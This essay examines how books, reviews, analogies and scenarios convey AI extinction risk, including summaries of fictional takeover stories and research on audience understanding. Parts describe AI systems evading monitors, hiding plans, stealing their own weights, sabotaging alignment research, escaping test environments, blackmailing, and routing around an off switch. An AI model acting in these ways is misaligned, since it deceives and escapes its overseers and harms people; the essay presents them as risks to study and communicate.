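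The Japanese critic yomoyomo (2026), in *触媒としての人工知能* ("Artificial Intelligence as Catalyst"), sides with Narayanan and Kapoor and dislikes what he calls AI doomerism. He was puzzled when the Japanese publisher sent him a proof of the book, but he credits the authors with working hard to bring an unpleasant conclusion to ordinary readers by telling stories about Chernobyl and the Wright brothers and keeping the text compact.

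Transformer's reviewer, who largely shares the authors' concern, called the book "a chore to read". He disliked its convoluted sentences and what he took to be a smug tone, though he acknowledged that other critics had found it extremely readable. He also said that the book mentions *chains of thought* (the working a model writes out before it answers) and *distillation* (training one model on another's output) without explaining either properly. Yet it spends five pages on how nuclear reactors work and why Chernobyl exploded.

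His complaint is more specific than McKee's. If he is right, the authors could have fixed the problem without lengthening the book, by cutting the reactor material and defining the terms. The problem resembles the error of Tullis and Feder's participants, who lost track of which questions were hard.

Scott Alexander raised a related doubt on Astral Codex Ten. The authors put most of their effort into showing that an AI would end up with the wrong goals. He thought they did this remarkably well, but wondered whether that was the step most people doubt. The Rethink Priorities survey suggests it often isn't, since people who rejected the extinction statement mostly gave other reasons.

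A reader can also find a book clear and still take away something the authors didn't mean. The Business Standard review begins with worries about a "superintelligent and sentient" AI, and its headline refers to the destructive potential of sentient AI, but the book's argument doesn't require sentience. The reviewer seems to have understood much of the case, since the review explains that a superintelligence might harm people without hating them. Even so, it gives newspaper readers the idea that the danger depends on machines having feelings.

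### What a book can do

Alexander compares the case for AI risk to the *Odyssey*, because nearly everyone thinks they know it but few have read any of it. He expected the book to bring a presentation several chapters long to tens of thousands of people who had heard only stray sentences before. A short video can make any one of the five steps vivid, but it has much less room to connect them, and a viewer who gets lost can't easily go back to find where.

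Critics also benefit from having a book to answer. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of a company that works on automating jobs, complain that people who predict disaster had never offered a standard argument or a single text to answer. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares's book comes closest, and then attack it. Before the book appeared, a critic who refuted one blog post could always be told that the real argument was in another.

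A new book also gives journalists a reason to cover its argument. Yudkowsky had been making his case for two decades when his book with Soares prompted The New York Times to profile him. *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* describes the book as a "distilled, mass-market version" of what the two had been telling insiders for years. A year later, the news site Zeteo introduced Soares as co-author of a bestseller in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, and announced that a reply by the sceptic Paris Marx would follow the next day.

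### What it costs

Books take a long time to write and publish. When Soares announced the title in May 2025, one reader asked why the book was still four months from publication if the threat was so close. A MIRI employee answered that this was about as fast as the industry goes, that a normal schedule would have taken another 3 to 20 months, and that MIRI expected a much smaller audience if it published the book itself. Lovely took nearly three years to write *Obsolete*. He announced a general release for 23 June 2026, but his newsletter post declaring the book out links to a newspaper adaptation from 10 September.

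A book also starts to go out of date before it is published. One of Yudkowsky and Soares's chapters deals with the old objection that nobody would be foolish enough to give a dangerous AI access to the internet. Alexander remembers when that objection needed an elaborate answer, but by 2025 companies routinely connected their systems to the internet, and he thought the chapter had become irrelevant.

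In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount what had happened since the book's publication, then ask how it had aged. They report that programmers now had AI agents that could do hours of software work, Anthropic had built a model with the hacking ability of a nation state, and OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment and attacked other companies. The book covers none of these events, although they are probably what would lead someone to pick it up today. The website can cover them, but only for readers who visit it.

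A bestseller doesn't necessarily pay for itself, either. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) reports that producing and promoting the book cost far more than it had earned. MIRI regards this as money spent on raising an alarm, but an author without an institution could hardly afford it. McKee attributes the limited reach of *Uncontrollable* partly to his lack of institutional backing, a famous name or a large following, and says that people who read it seem to like it.

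### How far the books reached

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* entered the New York Times list at number 7 for combined print and electronic non-fiction and number 8 for hardcover non-fiction, according to the forum post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. The list ranks books by one week's sales, and advance orders count towards the first week, so Soares had asked supporters to order early. His publishers had told him that 10,000 advance orders would give the book a good chance of making the list and that 20,000 would be a big deal.

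MIRI's appeal gives no sales figure, so these thresholds are the best available guide to sales. They suggest that the book sold in the low tens of thousands at most in its first week, though the total after a year must be higher. Supporters may have bought a large share of the early copies. McKee estimated that people already in the movement could account for 6,000 to 8,000, for instance by paying for reading groups. Someone who had seen early estimates replied that sales appeared to have passed that level, which would mean that at least some people outside the movement were buying the book.

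These numbers are also easy to overrate. Willison warns in *No, Most Books Don't Sell Only a Dozen Copies* that widely repeated claims about tiny book sales rest on misread data. One of them counted a single year's sales for every title in a database, including old ones. So a rumour that most books sell 99 copies is not a good reason to call 20,000 a triumph.

Lovely's figures are even harder to interpret. He reports that *Obsolete* was the top new release in Technology on Kindle and in Computer Science on Audible, and that retailers had run out of copies. They may have run out because demand was high or because they had ordered few copies from a small press. The book's website also lists coverage in Vox and Jacobin, which are likely to reach the left-leaning sceptics he was writing for.

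Hayakawa scheduled a Japanese translation of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for April 2026, and Penguin Random House sells an English edition in India for 999 rupees. On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky and Soares gave away 1,000 electronic copies, too few to enlarge its audience much unless the recipients tell others what they read.

The book's use by legislators may matter more than the number of copies. Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026, and MIRI says several members told its staff that the book had influenced their thinking. Senator Bernie Sanders travelled to Berkeley to film a conversation with the authors and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. According to yomoyomo, one of Sanders's staff asked why people couldn't just switch the AI off, so the authors explained the fourth step of the argument again in person.

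Endorsements can help get the attention of politicians who don't read the book. In *Today might be my last birthday*, a campaigner lists endorsements, the 2023 statement and Geoffrey Hinton's support among the things that make it easier to get governments to pay attention. MIRI collected praise from people as far apart politically as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, which makes it harder to dismiss the subject as partisan.

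All of this is evidence that the book got attention, but it doesn't show how many buyers finished it or whether they could explain it afterwards. In the same appeal, MIRI said it still needed to hire someone to measure which arguments and forms of communication were working.

### Books against posts, video and film

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 150 million views within days, according to the L.A. Times article *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026). The article added that Yudkowsky had tried for years to convey the same urgency with little success.

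A view may last only a moment, so comparing the time people spent is fairer. If 20,000 people listened to all six hours of the book, they spent 120,000 hours on it. If each view of Coxon's post lasted five seconds, the total is about 208,000 hours. Both assumptions are invented, but they suggest that a post can match a bestseller even in total attention. However, each listener in the example spends over 4,000 times as long on the subject as each viewer, which is enough to follow an argument rather than just learn that somebody is alarmed.

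Nobody knows how much the book contributed to later attention to warnings about AI. In December 2025, MIRI claimed that mainstream coverage of the industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence. But the introduction to a 2026 podcast, Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, describes a public that had moved on to using AI for work and birthday parties while Soares kept warning about it. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* notes that other researchers had resigned with similar warnings and received far less attention. It suggests that a famous mathematical result, the attack by OpenAI's agents or the obvious progress of AI may have made the difference, though its author says he doesn't know.

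Popular books also reach people through video. MIRI reports millions of views for interviews with Yudkowsky or Soares, including those by the science presenter Hank Green and the journalist Ezra Klein, and other people made videos explaining parts of the book. Even if many of those views were repeats or lasted only a minute, far more people have probably heard Yudkowsky or Soares talk about the book than have read it. MIRI planned to produce less new material in 2026 and to help others use its existing material, because people seemed more receptive when they heard about the problem from sources they already trusted.

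Feature films reach even more people. *Terminator 2* took about $205 million in American cinemas in 1991, when the average ticket cost $4.21, so Americans bought nearly 50 million tickets. The L.A. Times columnist could introduce the subject by naming *The Matrix*, *The Terminator* and *WarGames* and telling readers to take their pick. Readers' familiarity with the films saves a writer time, but the writer then has to correct ideas that came from them, such as robots that hate people.

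### Who is missing

The most obvious group these books miss is people who don't read books. In a 2021 Pew survey, 23% of American adults said they had not read even part of a book in the previous year, in any format. The figure was 39% among people with no education beyond high school and 11% among college graduates. In the Searchlight survey, graduates were also more likely to know how a chatbot produces its answers. So the people who most need an explanation of training are among the least likely to read one in a book, however clear it is.

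Price and format also keep some people from reading the book. The American hardcover costs $30, while MIRI's online introduction is free. People who need a translation have to wait. The Japanese edition came out about seven months after the original, and translations of popular science books into most languages come later than that or never.

Another missing group is people who read a lot but don't expect this subject to be worth their time. Williams (2026), in *Book review*, had been reading both favourable and hostile accounts of AI all year, but Yudkowsky and Soares's book was not on his list, and he found its title hyperbolic. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that the message might turn some people off but that somebody had to say it. Commenters on Soares's announcement worried more about the cover. Several thought it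 looked cheap, and one suggested asking people who buy books at airports instead of one another.

Some critics of the technology industry avoid books about AI extinction risk because they think the warning is a sales pitch. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking the audience at a talk about Paris Marx's book *Hyperscale* why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres have so little to do with each other. The audience laughed. Marx has called the extinction story science fiction that makes the companies' products sound more powerful. The audience was willing to spend an evening on a book about AI, so neither simpler vocabulary nor a shorter text would have persuaded them to read Yudkowsky and Soares. Lovely wrote *Obsolete* for such readers, and begins with what the companies intend to do to their jobs.

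## Analogies, parables and everyday examples

These books use comparisons early on. Bostrom begins with sparrows and an owl, Narayanan and Kapoor begin with vehicles, and Yudkowsky and Soares start their chapters with stories. Authors can't show readers a superintelligence, so they describe it by comparing it to something else.

### How a comparison teaches

The psychologist Dedre Gentner set out the standard account of analogy in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). She argued that people carry relations from a case they know to a new one and leave the surface features behind. A pupil who hears that an atom is like the solar system should conclude that the heavy nucleus attracts the lighter electrons, which therefore go round it, not that the nucleus is hot and yellow. Gentner also thought that people prefer to carry over relations that explain one another, such as the attraction and the orbiting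 in this example, rather than isolated ones.

If she is right, an analogy can't teach a relation that the reader doesn't already know from the familiar case. Gentner and Donald Gentner ran into this problem in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (1983), a study of how people picture electric current. People who pictured water in pipes tended to do better on problems about batteries, and people who pictured a crowd passing through gates did better on problems about resistors. But teaching people the water comparison helped less than the researchers expected, perhaps because many of the learners didn't understand water pressure either. McKee describes the same kind of problem when complaining that most people don't really know how evolution works.

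Readers can also understand a story without seeing how it applies. In experiments from the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave people a medical puzzle. A doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays, but a ray strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different sides. Roughly one person in ten found it unaided. About three in ten found it after reading about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. When the experimenters mentioned that the story might help, about three-quarters did. An author may therefore lose most of a parable's benefit by not adding a sentence to say how it applies.

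### Evolution and birth control

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host asked Soares why people shouldn't take hope from the fact that ChatGPT and Claude mostly seem to be trying to help. Soares answered with a comparison he and Yudkowsky use in their book. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced people who wanted sex and sweet food rather than as many descendants as possible. In the environment of the time, those wants led to descendants. Once people could make contraceptives and artificial sweeteners, they could satisfy those wants without having descendants.

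The analogy should show that a process keeps whatever scores well, that its product ends up with drives that merely went along with good scores, and that following those drives no longer leads to good scores when new options appear. A chatbot trained to please its users might likewise end up pursuing something that usually goes along with pleasing them, and its developers might not notice until it had other ways to get it.

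*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution, unlike AI developers, doesn't intend anything, but it also shows how to repair the argument by treating evolution as a *loss function*, the measure of error that training reduces. People don't try to minimise evolution's loss function, so AI systems may not try to minimise theirs. The philosopher William MacAskill shares Kraus's objection that developers can test and correct a system, and adds that they aim for a particular result and can look inside what they are making. In *Max Harms's Shortform*, Harms disagrees with MacAskill's overall verdict on the book but agrees that the evolution analogy is informative and of limited value.

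Evolution also differs from AI training in how little it preserves. As Pope (2023) points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the animals of one generation learn through many billions of steps, then die and lose all of it, leaving only a slight shift in inherited traits. He uses this to argue against the idea that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did, so it is a weaker objection to the argument about goals.

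*Selective Breeding as a Better Analogy for Gradient Descent* proposes breeding as a closer match than evolution, since a breeder, like a developer, selects for particular traits. The analogy would probably also work better on newcomers, who know dogs better than they know natural selection. But they could conclude either that selection causes unintended harm, because breeders who wanted flat faces produced pugs that struggle to breathe, or that it mostly works, because breeders who wanted friendly animals mostly got them. A defender of the evolution comparison can also reply that breeding has no equivalent of humans inventing contraceptives. No dog has gained the power to remake its surroundings, and no breeder could test how a dog would behave if it did.

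### "Grown, not built"

A second comparison, between AI and things that are grown, is meant to correct the belief that somebody wrote the chatbot's answers. Yudkowsky and Soares called a chapter "Grown, Not Crafted", and in their online *Resources for Chapter 2* they explain that AI systems run as code but are unlike traditional handcrafted software. People who build the systems use the comparison too. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, credits his co-founder Chris Olah with the phrase "grown more than they are built", and likens the process to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. Developers set the conditions but can't predict the exact structure that results. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard makes the same point with a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works.

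In this analogy, someone can control the conditions and still not understand the product. Trott argues in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that non-experts find this hard to accept because chatbots are human products, and people assume that somebody understands a human product even if they don't. In *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares show why the difference between growing and making a chatbot matters for how people read the news. When Grok 3, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, started calling itself MechaHitler in July 2025, somebody who thought that developers write a chatbot's lines would assume that they had written that one.

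Tomatoes are an awkward example, though, because a tomato seed reliably produces a tomato. The gardener gets what she wanted without understanding the plant, whereas specialists want to warn that AI developers may not get what they want. "Grown" may also suggest that the system is alive, or that nobody is to blame for how it turns out, although engineers choose the data and the scoring. The phrase also needs explaining. *New video from Palisade Research* announces a long film about the history of AI whose main goal is to get people to understand what the phrase means.

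### Apes, Midas, chess and leaded petrol

Specialists compare humans with apes to show readers how intelligence can bring control. People are weaker than chimpanzees but decide where chimpanzees live. The technical writer Tom Johnson, in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'* (2026), describes how Yudkowsky and Soares extend the idea to unfamiliar technology. A human fighting a chimp would rely on tools the chimp can't comprehend rather than on bigger muscles, and an Aztec warrior could not have guessed what a Spanish gun would do. But apes never designed people, tested them or chose what to reward them for, as developers do with AI. The Spanish also had thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of the defenders, so readers who know this may decide that the guns explain rather little of the conquest.

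Russell uses the story of King Midas, who asks that everything he touches turn to gold, gets exactly that and finds he can't eat. Midas's wish leaves out everything he took for granted. This illustrates outer alignment well, but it hides the problem of inner alignment, because the god carries out the wish perfectly. A newcomer could easily conclude that we only need to word the wish more carefully. In Ovid's version, Midas also gets to wash the gift away in a river, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second chance with advanced AI.

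Writers use the chess comparison to answer people who ask exactly how an AI would defeat us. A beginner who plays a strong chess program can't predict its moves, but she can predict that she will lose. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with an ice cube in hot water, which will melt even though nobody can say where each molecule will go. These predictions are safe because people have watched both things happen many times, but nobody has watched a superintelligence. Chess also begins with equal forces and an opponent who is certainly trying to win. An ordinary player will beat a program that starts with too few pieces, so the comparison leaves open whether an AI would start with enough to win.

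The story of leaded petrol illustrates how intelligent people with a stake in a product can fail to act on a danger they have every reason to see. Companies sold it for decades although public health experts had warned about it in the 1920s, and Thomas Midgley, the chemist who introduced it, defended it in public after suffering lead poisoning himself. McKee enjoyed this story and wanted more like it. The story gives no reason to think that AI is dangerous, so it only works on readers who already suspect that it is. Lead also did its harm slowly enough for scientists to measure it and governments to ban it, although the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, Algeria, took until 2021.

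### Aliens or pizza

In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's parables, bird-like aliens care intensely about how many stones are in their nests. The correct numbers are primes, such as 5, 7 and 11, but the aliens don't think of them mathematically. A correct nest just feels right to them, as 2 + 2 = 4 does to us. The parable shows how a value can seem self-evidently right to those who hold it and arbitrary to a different kind of mind.

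A familiar example would make this harder to see. If the story were about people who loved gold, readers would recognise greed and attribute it to the AI, which the authors don't want. Hardly anyone has an opinion about stones in nests. A strange example can weaken the assumption that anything clever must want roughly what people want, which is one of the main obstacles to the third step of the argument.

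The drawback is that readers have to learn about an invented planet before they can learn anything from it. Gentner's account implies that readers know none of the relations in an invented case, so the author must supply them all, and Johnson notes that this story goes on for pages. He enjoyed the parables and thinks they probably account for the book's popularity. But they didn't persuade him, because a writer can twist a story to prove almost anything, and he finished the book no more concerned about superintelligence than before.

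McKee looked for experiences that almost everyone has had. He used listening to music and baking cookies to explain the power of intelligence, ordering pizza and cleaning a room to explain alignment, a smartphone to explain control, and food poisoning to explain risk. A pizza order, for instance, leaves out nearly everything the customer expects, including that the pizza should arrive hot and that the driver shouldn't run anyone over on the way. Readers already understand this from experience, so the author can get to AI within a paragraph.

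But readers may also carry over the scale of a familiar example. A wrong pizza costs a few pounds, and the customer can send it back. The pizzeria also wants to satisfy her, which a specialist can't assume about a superintelligence. Food poisoning conveys the danger better, since a meal can look and smell fine and still put someone in hospital. McKee admits it is an empirical question whether alien parables put off readers without a science background, and nobody seems to have tested it.

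An author could use both the pizza order and the alien's nest. In *Learning Through Case Comparisons* (2013), Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn combined 57 experiments and found that people who compared cases learned more than people who studied a single case or took the cases one after another, by about half a standard deviation on average. The pizza order and the nest have almost nothing in common on the surface, so a reader who compares them will find little in common except the underlying relation.

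### One argument told twice

A useful test case is the claim that a system with almost any goal might resist being switched off, because newcomers often reply that people could just turn it off. The two versions below are illustrations that nobody has tried on readers. The first is a parable.

> On a dry island, people carved a stone figure to carry water from the spring to the cistern. It felt nothing and could only work out which step would leave more water in the cistern. Every evening somebody pulled a peg out of its back, and it stood still until morning. After a year it began to walk along the edge of the cliff, where nobody could get behind it. The islanders carved a second figure to gather shells and a third to sweep the path. Neither had ever met the first, but within a year both were walking along the cliff too.

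The writer then has to state how the analogy relates to the point being explained, because without that link it can't do any of its three tasks. The everyday example uses a sat nav.

When the road ahead is closed, a sat nav finds another way, whether you are driving to a wedding or the dentist. This requires no hostility to roadworks. The sat nav won't stop you switching it off, because it calculates only with roads. But a planner that calculated with everything that affects whether it arrives, including its own power supply, would treat the off switch as another obstacle to get around, like a closed road.

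| What a newcomer could wrongly infer | From which version | What the writer could add |
|---|---|---|
| The system is afraid of dying or resents its makers | Parable | A chess program protects its king without fear |
| It needs a body | Parable | A program could copy itself to another computer |
| The islanders were careless, and a better place for the peg would have solved the problem | Parable | A good enough planner would look for a way round that too |
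| This is a fairy tale, so the danger is as well | Parable | A real program that plans |
| Programmers wrote the rule about detours, so they could delete it | Sat nav | Developers train a chatbot and don't write its rules |
| Developers can enter a goal as exactly as an address | Sat nav | Nobody yet knows how to do that with a trained system |
| If it goes wrong, somebody arrives late | Sat nav | The same planning in a system that runs a power grid |
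| Today's sat navs would resist if they could | Sat nav | The argument applies only to much more capable planners |

Each version reinforces a mistake that surveys have found. The sat nav encourages the belief, held by two-thirds of Americans, that chatbots look up their answers or follow a script, because a sat nav does follow rules that programmers wrote. The parable encourages the belief that a machine needs feelings to do anything complicated, even though we read in its second sentence that the figure has none. An author who has interviewed a few readers would know which mistake to worry about.

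Readers who follow the subject may also confuse this argument with one about natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich examine how far natural selection can help us understand advanced AI. They report that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has argued that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection, which would give them instinctive drives for self-preservation and dominance. The stone figure needs no such instinct, so a reader can reject Hendrycks's argument and still accept the parable.

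### The charge that stories replace evidence

Neither the figure nor the sat nav is evidence that a real AI system would resist anything. Several critics think Yudkowsky and Soares forget this. Barnett and colleagues expected a book with such a title to be full of evidence, but found vague theoretical arguments illustrated by long parables and analogies. MacAskill called the fiction and parables "a distraction, and a poor substitute for arguments". Collier's *More Was Possible* describes the book as more accessible than the pair's earlier writing but less coherent, with many examples that don't quite make sense. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this dispute, one character asks why anybody would use an analogy with evolution to declare the problem intractable from an armchair, when its difficulty surely depends on the details of how AI works.

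Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, makes the narrower objection that the book never shows that a capable AI must come to want things. Parables are particularly bad at showing this, because the storyteller gives the character a goal, as with the stone figure above.

When Miller republished his review, he added a result that he thought suggested models might be starting to want things. Anthropic had told AI models to grade transcripts and said a negative judgement would lead to the author's "punishment". The models judged about 74% of the transcripts positively. When a positive judgement would lead to punishment instead, the figure fell to 3%. The models may only have been imitating considerate people in their training text, so this doesn't prove that they have lasting goals. But researchers can repeat and vary the experiment, which they can't do with a parable.

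As part of their reply, Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Introduction* that the book covers the entire core argument even without its website. Their defenders add that the evolution comparison was never meant to support the conclusion on its own. The book also argues that some faults in an AI system's goals would appear only after the system became more capable or built other systems, and that the danger would be much smaller if every fault appeared early and were easy to fix.

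They also have evidence for some claims. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* describes how the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed in 2023 that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opaque AI reasoning, and how researchers working on that problem at the top laboratories publicly contradicted it. This is much stronger evidence that AIs are "grown, not built" than the comparison with a tomato. But in a discussion under Rob Bensinger's *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill says he understood that the book would simplify its arguments but had hoped for the strongest version of them.

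*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* separates two uses of comparisons that this dispute tends to mix up. The first is to give an example. A writer who mentions cigarettes may change the mind of someone who doubts that any technology could do more harm than good, without yet claiming anything about AI. The second is to give a reason to believe a conclusion about AI, and problems start when readers take a comparison this way.

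A writer can check how much an argument depends on a comparison by deleting the comparison. Without the comparison to evolution, Yudkowsky and Soares can still say that training rewards behaviour and doesn't reveal the goals behind it, which people can test. Without the comparison to an ice cube, they have little support for the claim that extinction is easy to predict. The comparisons may still explain the argument well to people who reject it. The reviewer in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* calls the first two parts of the book the best available explanation for a general audience and would happily recommend it, but wasn't persuaded by its thesis.

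### Whether the wording changes minds

A comparison can be as short as one word. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read about rising crime in an invented city. Some read that crime was a beast and others that it was a virus. In the first experiment, the "beast" readers were 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to propose tougher enforcement.

Gerard Steen and colleagues tried again in 2014 with four experiments that included a version with no metaphor. They found that reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, with no difference between the versions. Thibodeau and Boroditsky then updated their materials because opinions about crime had shifted, and found the effect again in 2015. An older meta-analysis by Sopory and Dillard (2002) put the average correlation between metaphor and persuasion at 0.07, which would account for about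 half a percent of the variation in people's attitudes. Metaphor may well have an effect, but an author shouldn't expect a large one.

Critics of writing about AI often worry that words such as "thinks" and "wants" may lead readers to imagine a human mind. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on Americans with no background in computer science. They collected 900 responses and kept the 815 from people who got at least seven of nine comprehension questions right. Each person read a seven- or eight-page packet made from three published articles about either language models or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products.

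The researchers wrote two versions of each packet. In the human-like version, they wrote that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other, that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". They also changed who was acting, so that recommendation systems "make predictions" in one version and companies use them to make predictions in the other. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society.

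Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. When they combined the two technologies, 12 of 13 measures favoured the wording having no effect, and the other was inconclusive. For loss of control, the data were about seven times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one. The evidence was weaker for language models alone, where only seven of the 13 measures clearly favoured no effect and loss of control was inconclusive. The study also tested only one session, so it can't rule out an effect from years of such language.

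A separate group of 97 people read articles about severe risks: an overview of catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times report on Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of an experiment in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail. Their average rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, while it rose slightly in the other four groups. Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. This shows that opinions could shift within a single session, so stubborn participants are a less likely explanation for why wording had no apparent effect.

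The result for loss of control is harder to interpret. Agreement fell in all five groups, including the severe-risk group, which had just read the warnings. But the statements after reading were different and more extreme, such as that humans may become unable to turn off advanced AI, so fewer people would have agreed with them anyway. Agreement fell by 0.14 points in the severe-risk group and by 0.29 to 0.75 in the others. The warnings may therefore have increased concern about control, though Hou and colleagues report no test of that comparison.

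They also asked participants to describe a conversation with a chatbot, and report strong evidence that people used more human-like language after reading about severe risks. But they give a Bayes factor of 2.67, below their own threshold of 3 for moderate evidence, so either the number is a misprint or the claim is too strong.

The experiment measured opinions about AI, not whether readers understood how it works. Someone who thinks a chatbot gets angry and someone who thinks it only calculates could give the same answer to a question about losing control of AI. Writers can probably use "wants" as shorthand without alarming anybody, but they should still explain early that the word doesn't imply feelings.

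## Scenarios of how a disaster could happen

A reader can accept that a capable machine might find a way around its off switch and still wonder what it would do next. If a writer doesn't explain how a computer program could kill everyone, the writer seems not to know. But explaining it with a story commits the writer to a series of specific events, and a reader who finds one of them silly may dismiss the rest.

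In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) turns this into a principle. Under an old courtroom doctrine, a jury may disregard everything a witness says if the witness lied about one important fact. He proposes treating AI scenarios that rest on a plainly absurd premise the same way. His target was *AI 2040*, the sequel to *AI 2027*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a call to delay superintelligence until 2040. The principle is fair when a scenario's conclusion depends on the absurd premise, but much less fair when the author could replace that premise without changing the conclusion.

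### Why added detail convinces

Detail can also make readers believe a story too easily. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all, but Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people often judge that they are, an error called the *conjunction fallacy*.

In the best-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. They tended to think she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Perhaps they took "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, reproduces a reply to this objection. Tversky and Kahneman also ran a version with 86 people in which nobody saw both statements. When people ranked five statements from 1 (most likely) to 5, the feminist bank teller had an average rank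 of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4.

Experts also make the mistake of rating a detailed scenario as more likely than one of the events in it. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group, asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, gave a higher probability. The invasion gives a reason for the break, which makes the longer story easier to believe. Yudkowsky retold this experiment in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy* and asked readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. Eighteen years later, he published a detailed story about an AI called Sable.

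A reader absorbed in a story may think it more likely than it is. A hostile reader underestimates the overall risk by treating the low probability of one story as the probability of a disaster of any kind.

### One route or many

A made-up example shows how much those two probabilities can differ. Suppose a disaster story has six independent steps, each with a 70% chance of happening. The chance that all six happen is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. If there are ten independent routes to disaster, each as likely as this one, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − (1 − 0.7⁶)¹⁰, or about 71%.

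Both results depend on assuming independence. Steps within a single story often go together, since an AI that can break into a company's network can probably also steal money online. If an author estimated each step separately at 70%, the whole story could be much more likely than 12%. Without independence, multiplying is correct only if each 70% is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened.

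Dependence between stories usually lowers the chance that at least one of them happens. If all ten stories begin with the same step, such as an AI acquiring a goal its makers didn't intend, that chance falls from 71% to about 59%. If they share three steps, it falls to about 34%. However many stories an author adds, the chance can't exceed the probability that all the shared steps happen.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on there being many routes to disaster. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on their book's website, they say that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing than one, because an outcome is predictable when nearly all paths lead to it, but they had no room for ten. All of these stories would still assume a wayward AI, and they accept that their earlier arguments have to establish that assumption.

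Sceptics can object that the case for danger depends on several doubtful assumptions, whose probabilities must be multiplied together. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, calls this objection reasonable, but replies that it is hard to choose probabilities that put the chance of the full nightmare scenario within a decade below 5–10%.

### How Sable takes over

The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a fictional story in which a company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, on all its processors at once to solve hard mathematical problems. Sable finds a way of thinking that its monitors don't recognise, and hides its plans in the weaker version that Galvanic sells to the public. Copies of that version steal Sable's weights, pay for computing power with stolen cryptocurrency and recruit people who believe Sable is their boyfriend.

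Sable still needs people to keep the power on, so it doesn't kill everyone immediately. It releases a virus that feels like a light cold but, a month later, causes an average of twelve kinds of cancer. Desperate for cures, governments give Sable more and more computing power. Once it can manage without people, it either kills them directly or builds so much industry that the waste heat kills them.

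*Resources for Part II* says that the story of Sable isn't a prediction. The story often mentions other things Sable could have done, so that readers don't assume the outcome depends on one trick. The accompanying website also suggests other beginnings, including one in which AI progress stalls for years before somebody finds a better method.

They set the story in the near future because a later date would have required more invented technology, and they made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version. In a faster version, Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and Sable could have become a superintelligence straight away. That story would have fewer steps to dispute, but readers would learn almost nothing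 from it about how an AI could win.

### A forecast with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to predict what would happen. A fictional company, OpenBrain, gradually hands its research over to AI systems, one of which China steals. By late 2027, OpenBrain's staff have evidence that their best system is sabotaging alignment research, and a committee must decide whether to slow down. If the committee decides not to, AI systems run a robot economy and kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. If it decides to slow down, the company manages to align its AI, though a few people may end up with enormous power.

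The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. Separate documents explain their forecasts of computing power, AI goals and the speed of progress. Alexander, a co-author, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

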